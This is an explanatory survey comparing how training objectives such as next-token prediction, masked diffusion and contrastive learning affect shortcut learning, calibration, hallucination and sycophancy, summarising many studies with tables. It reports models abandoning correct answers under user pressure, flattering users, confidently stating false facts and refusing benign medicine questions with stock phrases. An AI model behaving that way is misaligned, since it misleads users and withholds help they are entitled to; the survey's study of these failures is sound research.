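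The generative classifiers did better than the discriminative ones on all five hard tests. On CelebA, however, a discriminative model trained on equal numbers of examples from each class reached 68.9%, almost the same as the generative one. The image models also differed in architecture and size, with 395 million parameters in the diffusion model and 26 million in ResNet-50. Li and colleagues found that larger ResNets did no better on Waterbirds, so size is unlikely to explain the generative classifiers' advantage, but architecture could.

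They propose that once a discriminative model finds a shortcut that classifies most training examples correctly and confidently, its loss on those examples falls close to zero, leaving little pressure to learn the intended cue. A generative model that finds the same shortcut still has to predict the rest of the input, so its loss keeps providing a training signal. On the toxic comments, the discriminative model's gradients, which drive its learning, shrank quickly on the majority of examples, while the generative model's didn't.

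### Does modelling the whole input prevent shortcuts?

Li and colleagues tested this explanation with three versions of one autoregressive architecture on the toxic comments:

| What the model learned to predict | Ordinary test | Worst group |
|---|---|---|
| The label, given the comment | 91.4% | 35.7% |
| The comment, then the label | 91.7% | 35.4% |
| The comment, given the label | 79.8% | 61.4% |

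The model that predicted the comment and then the label had to model the whole input, but it relied on shortcuts as much as the model that predicted only the label. Modelling the whole input is therefore not enough to reduce reliance on shortcuts. The model relied less on them only when it predicted the comment from the label and researchers used Bayes' rule to classify.

A perfect learner would give the same label probabilities in either order, so the difference must come from imperfect learning. The result has limited implications for chatbots, because a chatbot that judges a comment normally reads the comment before writing its verdict, and that order gave no protection.

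The 61.4% figure also calls for some caution. The text classifier, as Li and colleagues describe it, picks the label under which the comment is most probable, without adjusting for how common each label is. Toxic comments are a minority in this dataset, so the classifier may label more comments toxic than it would with that adjustment, which could raise worst-group accuracy but lower overall accuracy. Architecture evidently matters as well. In the larger comparison, the discriminative baseline that could use context on both sides scored 53.3% on the worst group, while the autoregressive version scored 35.7%.

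Adding a generative objective raised shape bias for Chang Ortega and colleagues but made no difference for the toxic comments. One possible reason is that their network used the same outputs to score labels and whole images, so learning about images directly changed the classification. The text model predicted the words and the label in separate steps.

Li and colleagues also use a toy problem to show when generative classification should help. The label is +1 or −1, and the true cue equals the label plus random noise with standard deviation $\sigma$. The shortcut has the same sign as the label 90% of the time. Linear discriminant analysis, a simple generative classifier, weights each cue by the gap between its averages for the two labels, divided by its variance within a label.

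If the shortcut always has size 1 and data are plentiful, its weight is $1.6/0.36$, or about 4.4. With $\sigma = 0.15$, the true cue's weight is $2/0.15^2$, or about 89, so the classifier practically ignores the shortcut. With $\sigma = 0.6$, the true cue's weight falls to about 5.6, and the classifier is right in only about 63% of cases where the cues disagree. In the experiments, which also included many irrelevant features, this noisier true cue made the generative classifier consistently worse than a discriminative one.

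The generative classifier therefore relies more on whichever cue is more consistent, which may not be the one its developers intended. If approval tracked the training signal more reliably than helpfulness did, a model with this tendency would rely more on approval.

Resistance to shortcuts doesn't guarantee resistance to other problems, such as missing text. In *Generative or Discriminative?*, Kasa, Gupta and colleagues (2025) trained text classifiers from scratch on nine datasets, then deleted random tokens until performance fell by 10%. Among their largest models, the masked diffusion classifier reached that point with 54% of tokens missing, the discriminative one with 51%, the generative autoregressive one with 38% and the masked language model with 34%. The masked language model's fixed masking rate of 15% may explain why it did so much worse than the diffusion model.

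### Human similarity judgements

A model's embeddings also show which features it treats as important, because inputs that share those features get similar embeddings. In the odd-one-out test, people see three pictures and choose the one least like the others. For a model, researchers find the two most similar embeddings and count the remaining picture as its choice.

Muttenthaler, Dippel and colleagues (2022), in *Human Alignment of Neural Network Representations*, ran this test with pictures of 1,854 kinds of object. People disagree, so even an ideal predictor would match only about 67% of their choices, while guessing would match 33%. Networks with the same architecture but different training objectives differed substantially in how well they matched people. Architecture and size made almost no difference, and accuracy on ImageNet predicted the match very poorly.

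Among self-supervised models, the contrastive methods SimCLR and MoCo-v2 did better on the odd-one-out test than Barlow Twins, SwAV and VICReg, which also compare two versions of an image but don't contrast it with other images. Methods that train a network to reassemble shuffled pieces or detect rotation did worst. Contrastive training may have an advantage because it rewards a model for learning what distinguishes one image from the rest, which is close to what the test measures. On ImageNet, however, Barlow Twins, SwAV and VICReg did better than SimCLR and MoCo-v2. Training data also mattered. Models that learned from captions or from a very large labelled collection matched 60% to 61.5% of human choices after a fitted linear adjustment.

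Takahashi, Sasaki and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Fine- and Coarse-grained Structural Correspondences Between Deep Neural Networks*, tried to pair each object in the human data with the same object in a model, using only the distances between objects. This worked for about 20% of objects with the best CLIP models. Self-supervised models trained only on images, whether by contrastive methods or masking, did no better than chance, although they did group objects into broad categories such as animals and vehicles. The team attributes CLIP's advantage to language. Chang Ortega and colleagues cite a 2024 study in which diffusion models matched people's odd-one-out choices no better than ordinary ImageNet classifiers, even though diffusion models have a high shape bias.

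*Human-like Object Grouping in Self-supervised Vision Transformers* (Adeli, Ahn and colleagues, 2026) compared newer objectives on one transformer architecture. People judged whether two dots on a photo were on the same object, and were right 90% of the time. The researchers then trained a small classifier to make this judgement from each model's activations. The DINO models use self-distillation, in which a network learns to match the output of a slowly changing copy of itself that sees a different view of the same image. MAE learns to reconstruct hidden parts of an image.

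| Model | Objective | Large dataset | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv3 | Self-distillation | Yes | 91.9% |
| DINOv2 | Self-distillation | Yes | 89.0% |
| MAE | Masking | No | 80.7% |
| DINO | Self-distillation | No | 76.5% |
| Supervised | Human labels | Yes | 72.2% |
| Supervised | Human labels | No | 70.6% |

Self-distillation ranks first in the table, but only with a large dataset. Without one, masking did better, and the study didn't test masking with a large dataset. The comparison with models trained on human labels is more informative, because both self-supervised methods beat those models even without extra data.

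Adeli and colleagues also fine-tuned supervised transformers to reproduce a self-supervised model's pattern of similarities between parts of an image. The fine-tuned models then predicted people's reaction times better, so a supervised network can learn some of this human-like grouping after its original training if developers give it the right target.

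## Calibration and false statements

A classifier that relies on the wrong cue does less harm if its confidence drops when the cues disagree, because people can then check the doubtful cases. Likewise, a chatbot that sometimes invents dates does less harm if its confidence is lower for the invented ones. A model is calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right, so that about 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are correct. Next-token prediction and masked diffusion both train on cross-entropy, which favours calibration, so we might expect both to produce calibrated models. Whether they do depends partly on how we define a model's confidence.

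### What counts as confidence

In a multiple-choice test, the probabilities a model gives to the tokens A, B, C and D are its confidence in the four answers. This works less well for open questions, because the model's probability is split between different wordings of the same answer. Asked for the capital of France, a model may write "Paris", "It's Paris" or "The capital of France is Paris".

Researchers can instead sample many answers to the same question, group them by meaning, and take the largest group's share as the model's confidence. If 35 of 50 answers mean Paris, the confidence is 70%. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues, 2025) calls a model semantically calibrated if this confidence matches its accuracy.

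A model can also state its confidence in words, as in "I'm 90% sure". That figure is more generated text, so it needn't agree with either of the other measures. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that 11 popular models were overconfident on average, especially on hard tasks, but underconfident on the easiest ones. Reinforcement learning can improve stated confidence, but *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) notes that the figures often still cluster around a few values. Stated confidence can also shift when a user objects, so it partly reflects sycophancy. It is the least useful measure for comparing pretraining objectives because models mostly learn to state their confidence in post-training.

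### Measuring calibration

The standard measure is expected calibration error (ECE). Researchers sort a model's $N$ answers into bins by confidence, then compare the average confidence in each bin with the accuracy there:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{n_m}{N} \left| \text{acc}_m - \text{conf}_m \right|$$

Here $n_m$ is the number of answers in bin $m$. Suppose a model answers ten questions:

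| Confidence | Answers | Correct | Accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 5 | 3 | 60% | 30 points |
| 50% | 5 | 2 | 40% | 10 points |

Each bin holds half of the answers, so the ECE is 0.5 × 0.30 + 0.5 × 0.10 = 0.20.

A model can have an expected calibration error (ECE) of zero and still be wrong most of the time. If it answers 100 obscure questions with 10% confidence in each answer and gets ten right, it is perfectly calibrated and has made 90 false statements. Training with cross-entropy does not discourage this. If the training text contains no information about a person's birthday, a perfect learner assigns equal probability to every date. It will still name a date whenever the texts it imitates would name one, and it will be wrong more than 99% of the time.

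ECE also doesn't measure whether confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. A model that is right 40% of the time and reports 40% confidence in every answer has an ECE of zero, but its confidence doesn't help anyone decide which answers to check. *LLMs Show No Signs Of Individuated Metacognition* (2026) distinguishes between calibration as matching frequencies and calibration as ranking. A common measure of ranking is AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. The model in the table scores 0.60, counting ties as half.

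### Why log loss favours calibration

Cross-entropy makes a perfect learner calibrated, and Nakkiran and colleagues have an argument for expecting the same of many real models.

Take all the questions on which a model is 70% confident in its most common answer, and suppose that answer is right only 60% of the time. The model could multiply the probability of every wording of its favourite answer by 6/7, which brings the total down to 60%, and multiply the probability of everything else by 4/3. Its average loss on these questions would change by

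$$0.6 \log \tfrac{7}{6} - 0.4 \log \tfrac{4}{3} \approx -0.023 \text{ nats}$$

This is a simple adjustment that lowers the loss, so pretraining should already have found it. Nakkiran and colleagues prove that a model is perfectly calibrated in this sense exactly when no adjustment of this type would lower its loss. They assume, but don't prove, that training finds all the simple adjustments, and they support this assumption by proving weaker statements.

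The argument has several conditions:

- **The loss must be cross-entropy or similar.** This covers pretraining and instruction tuning on example responses, but not most preference training or reinforcement learning.
- **The questions must resemble the training text.** Nakkiran and colleagues would not expect calibration on a set of questions about common misconceptions, for example.
- **Training must stop before the loss on new text starts to rise.** Developers of image classifiers often continue past this point, which may explain why some classifiers are badly overconfident. Heavy repetition of the data could do the same to a language model.
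- **The adjustment must be easy to learn.** An autoregressive model can only make "Paris" less likely by changing its next-token probabilities, starting with the first word. To do this it needs an estimate, before it has written anything, of how likely it is to end up at Paris.

The last condition should hold for short factual answers. It should fail when a model works through a hard maths problem, because the result usually isn't predictable until the working is done.

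Nakkiran and colleagues tested these predictions in more than 650 experiments on models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, sampling 50 answers to each maths or trivia question. Nearly all the base models were well calibrated when they answered in a word or a sentence. Their calibration did not depend on model size or accuracy.

Many of the instruction-tuned models were overconfident. The most informative comparison used three versions of Mistral 7B. The base model and a version fine-tuned on example responses were fairly well calibrated, but calibration was much worse after the fine-tuned version also went through preference training. The two well-calibrated versions were trained only with cross-entropy loss, so the change of loss is a more likely cause than the chat format.

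Base models were calibrated on maths problems when they answered immediately, but became underconfident when they reasoned step by step first. Their most common answer was almost always right, but many attempts ended in various wrong answers, so the most common answer made up a low share of the total. The team also trained a small add-on for each model to predict, from the question alone, how the model's own answers would be distributed. On grade-school maths, models for which this prediction was easier to learn were also better calibrated, as the argument implies.

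Base models and assistants show a similar contrast on multiple-choice tests. In *Your Pre-trained LLM is Secretly an Unsupervised Confidence Calibrator*, Luo, Wang and colleagues (2025) used the base model's calibration to correct the assistant's through temperature scaling, which divides a model's raw scores by a single number before turning them into probabilities. They chose the number that brought the assistant's confidence closest to the base model's on questions where both gave the same answer. For the assistant version of Gemma 3 12B, this cut the ECE on MMLU from 23.7% to 8.6% without an answer key. An overconfident assistant may therefore come from a well-calibrated base model, so its overconfidence is weak evidence about the effects of the pretraining objective.

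### Calibration over long outputs

A model that is well calibrated on short answers may not be well calibrated over a page of text. During pretraining, an autoregressive model predicts each word from the human writing before it. When it generates text, it also predicts from its own earlier words, so one strange word can lead to more strange words later.

*On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models* (Cao, Valiant and Liang, 2025) measures this drift by comparing a model's entropy with its log loss. Entropy is the model's average negative log-probability on text it generates itself, and log loss is the same average on human text. A model is entropy calibrated if the two are equal.

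In the two-city world, a model that gives New York its true probability of 0.9 has an entropy and log loss of 0.325 nats each. A model that gives New York 0.99 has a log loss of 0.470 but an entropy of only 0.056, so it is far too confident. Entropy calibration doesn't guarantee accuracy, though, because a model that gives each city 0.5 also has equal entropy and log loss, both 0.693.

Real base models tend to have too much entropy. Cao and colleagues had models with up to 72 billion parameters continue Wikipedia articles, stories and computer programs for up to 1,024 tokens. On articles and stories, the models' entropy per token kept rising as they wrote, while their log loss on human text stayed flat or fell slightly.

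Larger models were hardly better on ordinary text. The error shrank roughly in proportion to scale raised to the power −0.1, so a tenfold reduction would take ten billion times the scale. For code, the exponent was about −0.3, so the same reduction would take roughly 2,000 times the scale. Cao and colleagues suggest that the difference comes from rare words and ideas. A model that has seen something only once in training may later generate it and then fail to continue coherently. Ordinary text keeps adding new rare words and ideas as the collection grows, whereas code has fewer of them.

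Chatbots can still write long, coherent replies. Lowering the temperature and instruction tuning both reduce entropy, but they also raise the model's log loss on human text. The largest instruction-tuned models ended up with too little entropy.

A masked diffusion model also builds on its own output as it fills in blanks, so its errors can accumulate. Cao and colleagues tested only autoregressive models, so their results don't show whether errors accumulate faster or slower in diffusion models.

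### Confidence in masked diffusion models

The log-loss argument applies to each prediction that a masked diffusion model makes in training. If the blanks are random and the model gives its top word a 70% probability, that word should be right about 70% of the time. But most samplers fill in the most confident predictions first instead of choosing blanks at random.

This wouldn't matter for a perfect learner, but a real model may be calibrated only on average. Suppose it gives 90% to its top choice for some punctuation marks and an equal number of names, and is right about all of the punctuation but only 80% of the names. If the names tend to reach 90% early in sampling, the sampler will commit to many wrong names, and the rest of the text will have to be consistent with them.

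The pattern of blanks also affects reliability. In *Discrete Diffusion Language Models Are Training-Free Multi-Label Classifiers*, Kumar (2026) asked diffusion models which labels applied to a document by having them fill a row of blanks with yes or no. The first answer was "yes" for 99.4% of the documents in one dataset and for all of them in another. Asking about one label at a time removed the position effect. Kumar argues that a long row of blanks after a complete prompt is very different from the usual training input. Training at every masking rate evidently doesn't make a model reliable on every pattern of blanks.

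There is also a problem with scoring whole answers. Two recent studies of calibration in diffusion models use the geometric mean of the token probabilities at the moment the sampler fixes each token:

$$c = \left( \prod_{i=1}^{n} c_i \right)^{1/n}$$

This score is the geometric mean of the token probabilities, not the probability that the answer is right. If a model gives a 20-token answer a total probability of 50%, the answer's score is $0.5^{1/20}$, or 97%. Even a perfect learner could therefore look badly overconfident on this measure, however it was trained, so a high expected calibration error (ECE) based on such scores doesn't refute the log-loss argument.

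*Unsure but Certain* (Yadav, Patro and Agneeswaran, 2026) compared LLaDA and Dream with Llama 3 8B and Qwen2.5 7B on grade-school maths problems, with and without typing errors in the questions. The errors cut LLaDA's accuracy from 56% to 37%, but its average confidence fell only from 98.8% to 98.2%. Its expected calibration error rose from 0.428 to 0.610.

| Model | Type | Wrong answers above 95% confidence, clean | Same, with typing errors | AUROC, clean | AUROC, with typing errors |
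|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaDA | Diffusion | 100% | 99% | 0.664 | 0.575 |
| Dream | Diffusion | 78% | 18% | 0.565 | 0.540 |
| Llama 3 | Autoregressive | 2% | 2% | 0.741 | 0.628 |
| Qwen2.5 | Autoregressive | 8% | 9% | 0.624 | 0.612 |

Much of the gap in high-confidence errors between LLaDA and Llama 3 depends on the choice of a 95% cutoff. Temperature scaling reduced LLaDA's figure from 99.2% to 0.4% without changing how its answers ranked. Llama 3 was also very overconfident, with an ECE of 0.576 on the questions with typing errors, but its confidence in wrong answers tended to be below 95%.

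Yadav and colleagues put more weight on ranking, and argue that typing errors harm it more in diffusion models than in autoregressive ones. Their figures give this only weak support. On average, the diffusion models' AUROC was 0.068 lower than the autoregressive models' on clean questions and 0.063 lower on questions with typing errors, so the errors didn't widen the gap. Llama 3's AUROC fell more than LLaDA's. The study compares only two models of each type, and they differ in data and post-training as well as objective. Yadav and colleagues limit their claim to these systems, and note that the confidence scores for the two types are constructed slightly differently.

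They also argue that the sampler can't explain why LLaDA ranks its answers worse when the questions contain errors, because it works the same way on both sets of questions. Even if they are right, the sampler could still contribute to the gap between diffusion and autoregressive models.

LLaDA did much better when the team drew ten extra answers to each question and used the level of agreement as the confidence. On the questions with typing errors, its ECE fell from 0.610 to 0.117 and its AUROC rose from 0.575 to 0.842. The weights were the same, so most of the apparent overconfidence came from the original way of measuring confidence. The new measure is close to the semantic confidence that Nakkiran and colleagues used. A fairer test of the objective would apply their full method to LLaDA's base version, which has not been instruction-tuned.

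LLaDA's activations also contained information about correctness that its confidence score didn't capture. A simple probe on them reached an AUROC of 0.665 on the questions with typing errors. The same kind of probe raised Llama 3's AUROC from 0.628 to 0.721, so this isn't specific to diffusion models. For LLaDA, the probe improved ranking on only five of 11 benchmarks.

Jiang and Park (2026), in *Bayesian Entropy-Based Reordering for Calibrated Diffusion Language Models*, tried to improve calibration by changing the sampler. Their method, BAYESER, makes ten slightly altered versions of the model's weights and averages their predictions. It then fills the blanks where the averaged prediction is least spread out. They had no autoregressive control, so their results compare samplers and not objectives. These are the ECE figures for Dream, in percent:

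| Task | Most confident first | Least spread first, original predictions | BAYESER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programming (MBPP) | 29.2 | 29.0 | 16.3 |
| Programming (HumanEval) | 30.9 | 27.3 | 20.2 |
| Grade-school maths (GSM8K) | 10.0 | 7.1 | 6.5 |
| Number puzzles (Countdown) | 66.5 | 60.1 | 25.7 |

BAYESER kept accuracy within a percentage point of the standard sampler on the first three tasks and raised it from 18.9% to 27.8% on the puzzles. The middle column shows the results of changing only how the sampler chooses which blanks to fill, which mostly had a small effect. Averaging the altered versions seems to have produced most of the effect on MBPP and Countdown.

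The method helped LLaDA much less. Its ECE fell from 47.6% to 43.6% on MBPP and from 17.5% to 16.7% on GSM8K, and rose slightly on a harder maths test. The sampler can affect how calibrated a diffusion model appears, but the size of the effect varies a lot between models.

### Turning contrastive scores into probabilities

CLIP scores an image and a caption by the cosine similarity of their embeddings, which lies between −1 and 1. To choose among 1,000 labels, software can exponentiate the scores and divide each by the total. With raw cosines, even a perfect match could never look likely. If the right label scored 1 and all the others scored −1, the right one would get

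$$\frac{e^{1}}{e^{1} + 999\, e^{-1}} \approx 0.7\%$$

CLIP therefore multiplies the cosines by a number learned in training. With a multiplier of 100, a label whose cosine is 0.03 higher than another's gets 20 times the probability.

The log-loss argument does apply to contrastive training, but only to the exercise that the model practises, which is to pick the true partner from a set of candidates drawn from the data. Image classification is a different exercise because each label appears once on the list, however common or rare it is. The ideal contrastive score leaves out each label's overall frequency, so developers have to put it back in to recover the label's probability:

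$$p(y \mid x) \propto p(y)\, e^{s(x, y)}$$

Suppose that, for one photo, $e^{s(x, y)}$ is three times as large for "wolf" as for "dog". The scores alone give "wolf" a probability of 75%. But if the collection has 50 times as many dogs as wolves, the correct probability of "dog" is 94%. A contrastive model that is perfectly calibrated on its training task can therefore be badly calibrated as a classifier.

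Temperature scaling can correct a multiplier that is too large or too small, but it can't supply the missing frequencies, which require a separate adjustment for each label. Developers may also need to refit the temperature when they reword the labels, since CLIP's accuracy and shape bias both changed when Jaini and colleagues replaced a single wording with 80 different ones.

A search may have no good match, and a fixed score cutoff would be an unreliable way to detect this. Contrastive scores contain a free term that can differ between queries, so the same score may indicate a good match for one query and a poor match for another.

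### Hallucination in diffusion models

Calibration doesn't determine how often a model makes false statements, so researchers have to measure that separately. *Lost in Diffusion* (Guo and Tan, 2026) compared hallucination (output that conflicts with the prompt or the training data) in base versions of two pairs of models, LLaDA with Llama 3 and Dream with Qwen2.5. Guo and Tan asked the models 5,000 factual questions based on Wikipedia and had them describe 2,000 made-up species and medicines whose names recombined real ones.

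| | Llama 3 | LLaDA | Qwen2.5 | Dream |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Declined to answer a factual question | 28.7% | 21.4% | 18.1% | 27.0% |
| Answered falsely, when it did answer | 85.9% | 95.1% | 89.1% | 92.5% |
| Answered correctly, out of all questions | 10.3% | 3.9% | 9.1% | 6.0% |
| Treated an invented name as real | 73.4% | 87.1% | 94.1% | 98.5% |

Both diffusion models gave false answers more often than their autoregressive counterparts. The main reason seems to be that they had learned fewer of the facts, which is a difference in ability. A greater tendency to answer doesn't explain both results, since LLaDA declined to answer less often than Llama 3 but Dream declined more often than Qwen2.5.

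The invented names are a better test of disposition because there are no facts to recall, although a model still needs some knowledge to notice that a name is unfamiliar. The diffusion models did worse on these names too, but the difference between Dream and Qwen2.5 was about four points, while the two autoregressive models differed by almost 21.

Some of the false answers were not plausible errors at all. Guo and Tan had people label 200 hallucinated outputs from the diffusion models, which could show more than one type of failure:

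- **Incomplete denoising** (60% of LLaDA's outputs and 44% of Dream's): the text collapses into fragments or empty symbols, often when the question is about something rare.
- **Context intrusion** (38% and 58%): the answer suddenly turns to an unrelated subject, such as a coding tutorial. Guo and Tan think this happens when the sampler places a common token, such as a number, further along in the text and the model then writes towards it.
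- **Premature termination** (18% and 13%): the answer breaks off, typically because separately written parts don't fit together.

These failures all come from early mistakes that the sampler can't undo. An autoregressive model can't delete a wrong word either, and it may go on to write several sentences that support the mistake. A diffusion model could in principle do better because it uses the whole text as context, but plain masked diffusion can't revise a token, even if later words make it implausible. A wrong token near the end can also distort everything before it, which can't happen when a model writes from left to right.

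On longer answers, Dream's combined score for accuracy and coverage rose steadily as Guo and Tan increased the number of sampling steps from 128 to 1,024, while LLaDA's stayed at about 0.27. They attribute this difference to the order in which the models fill in tokens, which is mostly left to right for LLaDA and freer for Dream. The freer order may also explain why context intrusion was more common in Dream.

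The results for instruction-tuned models were mixed. The diffusion assistants were actually less likely to accept invented names:

| Autoregressive assistant | Accepted invented names | Diffusion assistant | Accepted invented names |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 96.3% | LLaDA 8B | 87.1% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 79.6% | Dream 7B | 48.0% |
| Ling-mini-2.0 | 80.2% | LLaDA2.0-mini | 39.3% |

The evidence does not support crediting diffusion for this. Dream often refused to discuss medicines, and two stock phrases accounted for 861 of LLaDA2.0-mini's 1,215 refusals. On the ordinary factual questions, LLaDA2.0-mini's false-answer rate was 89.9%, close to the 90.6% of Ling-mini-2.0, the autoregressive model it started from. Post-training alone can have a larger effect than the differences between the paired base models. Llama 3 accepted 73.4% of the invented names as a base model and 96.3% as an assistant.

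### Explaining the hallucination gap

The sampler is responsible for at least part of the gap. With the same weights, Dream made fewer factual errors when it used more steps, and the broken outputs look like failures to assemble a text. Filling several blanks at once can't explain the gap, because the main comparison used as many steps as there were tokens. The order in which the sampler fills blanks and its inability to revise them are more likely causes. Guo and Tan did not test newer models that can edit their earlier tokens.

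Immature training probably also contributes. Guo and Tan point out that the diffusion models had not been trained to fill such long stretches of blanks (up to 1,024 tokens), so their hallucination rates may be lower in normal use. Dream may also have lost some of Qwen2.5's knowledge during conversion.

The evidence for a direct effect of the objective is weak, and next-token prediction and masked diffusion have the same optimum, which gives no reason to expect one. An indirect effect is more plausible, because diffusion needs considerably more compute to learn the same text. A diffusion model trained with an ordinary amount of compute may therefore know fewer facts and answer more questions wrong. That would fit LLaDA's low share of correct answers, although its training data also differ from Llama 3's. More training should shrink this part of the gap, but errors caused by the sampler could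 remain until developers change how the model generates text.

Researchers could separate these explanations by giving the same factual questions to DiffusionGemma or Nemotron-Labs-Diffusion in both of their writing modes.

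## Sycophancy

In one form of sycophancy, a model gives a wrong answer because the user suggested it, even though it can produce the right one. Other forms have less to do with facts, and a change in training can make one form more common and another less common.

### Three behaviours with one name

A sycophantic chatbot may agree with whatever opinion the user holds, telling a libertarian that the government should cut arts funding and a socialist that it should spend more. It may abandon a correct answer under pushback, saying that 7 × 8 is 56 but switching to 54 when the user insists on it. It may also protect the user's self-image, telling a man who shouted at his sister over a parking space that his anger was understandable without mentioning that he owes her an apology.

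Researchers can check a model's response against a right answer only when the user pushes back on a factual question. To measure sycophancy about opinions, they have to test whether the model's view changes with the user's. To measure sycophancy about the user's self-image, they usually compare the model's advice with advice from people.

Tests of different behaviours can rank the same models in opposite orders. Ye, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) reviewed 70 papers in *What Counts as AI Sycophancy?* and pointed out that Google's Gemini ranks as the most sycophantic model on SycEval, which tests how models respond to pushback, but the least on ELEPHANT, which tests how much they protect the user's self-image. Of the 106 experts they surveyed, about 94% agreed that sycophancy is a significant problem in current AI systems, but the experts disagreed about which behaviours count, especially when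 a model only softens its tone or leaves out criticism.

The behaviours also look different inside a model. Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing*, looked for directions in a model's activations that correspond to agreeing with a false claim, agreeing with a true claim and praising the user. The two agreement directions were almost identical in the early layers (cosine similarity 0.99) and nearly perpendicular by layer 25 (0.07). The praise direction was close to perpendicular to both throughout. When the team strengthened or weakened one behaviour by changing the activations, the others hardly changed.

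Even a model's responses to pushback may involve more than one mechanism. *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) reports that a vague objection such as "Are you sure?" engages largely different attention heads from those engaged when a user names a specific answer. If researchers found that a training objective affected one of these behaviours, they would still have to test the others.

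### When a model should change its answer

Users are sometimes right, so a model that never changed its answer would be useless in a different way. Bayes' rule gives a standard for how much a claim should move it. Suppose a model gives answer A a probability of 90% and answer B 10%, and the user says that the answer is B. Suppose also that users say this in 60% of conversations where B is right and in 20% of those where A is right. Then

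$$\frac{p(B \mid \text{claim})}{p(A \mid \text{claim})} = \frac{p(\text{claim} \mid B)}{p(\text{claim} \mid A)} \times \frac{p(B)}{p(A)} = \frac{0.6}{0.2} \times \frac{0.1}{0.9} = \frac{1}{3}$$

B now has a probability of 25%. The model should be less confident in A than before but still answer A. If the user had instead pasted a textbook page that was 50 times as likely to turn up if B were right, B would rise to 85% and the model should switch. If the user only repeats the claim more angrily, the repetition adds almost no evidence, and B should stay near 25%.

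A less certain model should change its answer more easily. If it had started at 60% for A and 40% for B, the same unsupported claim would have raised B to 67%, and switching would be reasonable even if A was correct. Pushback tests would usually count this switch as sycophancy, because they count any switch from a right answer to a wrong one. This could bias a comparison between training objectives. Diffusion models tend to learn less than autoregressive models trained with the same compute, and might switch more often for that reason alone.

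*Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (Ma, Zou and colleagues, 2026) measured switches from right answers to wrong ones and from wrong answers to right ones. When a model's first answer was right, the user suggested a wrong one and asked whether the model was sure. When its first answer was wrong, the researchers gave it a reference note with the evidence for the right one.

| Model | Gave up a right answer under pressure | Corrected a wrong answer, given a reference note | Same, with the note presented as the user's view |
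|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 70.5% | 60.7% | 53.9% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 73.6% | 64.1% | 55.6% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 49.9% | 59.8% | 44.7% |
| Qwen3 8B | 17.1% | 53.7% | 40.0% |

Both Llama models were more likely to abandon a right answer for no good reason than to correct a wrong one for a good reason. Qwen3 was much more selective, so a model can resist pressure and still learn from evidence, but training this selectivity into a model is hard. When Ma and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 to hold its ground on a fact-checking task, it gave in to pressure 32.9 percentage points less often but also used the reference notes 53.7 points less often.

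The length of the reply also matters. *Room to Reconsider* (2026) reports that models that can't finish reasoning tend to change right and wrong answers alike. With enough room to reason, self-correction becomes a larger effect than caving. The paper recommends that benchmarks allow full replies and report how often models do each.

### Three explanations

**Imitation.** People often talk with others who share their views, so in ordinary text an opinion is often followed by agreement. If 70% of the replies to a certain kind of remark agree with it, a perfect learner would agree 70% of the time. Next-token prediction and masked diffusion would both lead to this result, since they share an optimum. A contrastive model can't write a reply, but it could learn to give a high score to an opinion paired with a reply that agrees.

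Models may become sycophantic because raters reward flattery during preference training. Cheng (2025) found that participants rated sycophantic responses as higher in quality, trusted the sycophantic model more and were more willing to use it again. In this explanation, the pretraining objective plays no direct role, since the same raters would presumably reward flattery from a diffusion model too.

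**In-context updating.** *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (Shapira, Cheng and Orgad, 2026) argues that a model may treat what the user says as evidence and give it too much weight. The study gave four frontier models multiple-choice questions that they could answer correctly, and added a claim in favour of a wrong option. The models also followed such claims when they came from someone other than the user. They followed experts and reference works far more often than they followed users, and they followed a source more often when the prompt gave it a better track record. An unsupported claim from the user still had slightly more influence than one from a neutral third party.

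When Shapira and colleagues told models that only an independent grader would see their answers, a user's false claim influenced those answers about as much as when the user could see them. This counts against the idea that models agree only to please whoever reads the answer. Preference training could still be the origin of the behaviour, because a model that learned to agree by pleasing raters could keep doing so when the user can't see its answers.

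They also found more direct evidence inside the models. In two open models, they set 1,000 of the billions of weights to zero, choosing ones that supported giving in to users. The models then gave in less often, but they also accepted fewer corrections from reliable sources. When they chose weights using only examples of reliable sources, about a third of the selection was the same, compared with 70% to 85% when they repeated the original selection with different examples. They found no consistent evidence that flattery and excessive sympathy use the same mechanism, so this explanation mainly applies to sycophancy about facts.

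Shapira and colleagues studied only models that had already been through post-training. Pretraining plausibly teaches models to use claims as evidence, because one statement in a text usually helps to predict the others. Masked diffusion teaches this too, and also teaches the model to use statements that come later in the text. Imitation and in-context updating are therefore both ways for pretraining to contribute to sycophancy, but neither is specific to next-token prediction. A model trained with any objective that captures the same text could inherit the tendency.

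### The dispute over base models

If pretraining produces sycophancy, base models should already show it. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) traces the early evidence to Perez and colleagues, who reported in 2022 that larger language models more often repeat the user's preferred answer. In their test, a user gives a short biography, states an opinion and asks which of two options the model supports. Large models strongly preferred the option that matched the user's view, and those with no reinforcement learning did so about as strongly as those with it. Perez and colleagues suggested that the models had learned this from online discussions between like-minded people.

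An independent researcher then asked OpenAI's base models the questions about language research and got a very different result. The original GPT-3 agreed with the user 53.7% of the time and a newer base model 53.5%, where 50% would mean the user's opinion had no effect. Larger base models were no more sycophantic than smaller ones, although some of OpenAI's instruction-tuned models were clearly sycophantic. Changing the wording just before the answer changed the two base models' scores only slightly, to 56.7% and 52.6%.

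Some readers suspected that Anthropic's starting model was not a pure base model. In related work, the company had first fine-tuned its models to behave as they did when prompted with 14 conversations with a polite and helpful assistant, which could have taught them to agree. But the 2022 paper describes the models without reinforcement learning as pretrained language models. The companies also used different training text, so both results could be correct.

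There is also some doubt about what the test measures in a base model. One of its biographies introduces Mark, a language researcher who says that work on interpreting models is important. The text then asks whether "you" agree that most of this work is on the wrong track. When the prompt ends with "Answer:" and doesn't mention an assistant, a base model could reasonably continue as if Mark were filling in a survey. It would then give Mark's opinion because it was predicting his answer, not because it was deferring to him.

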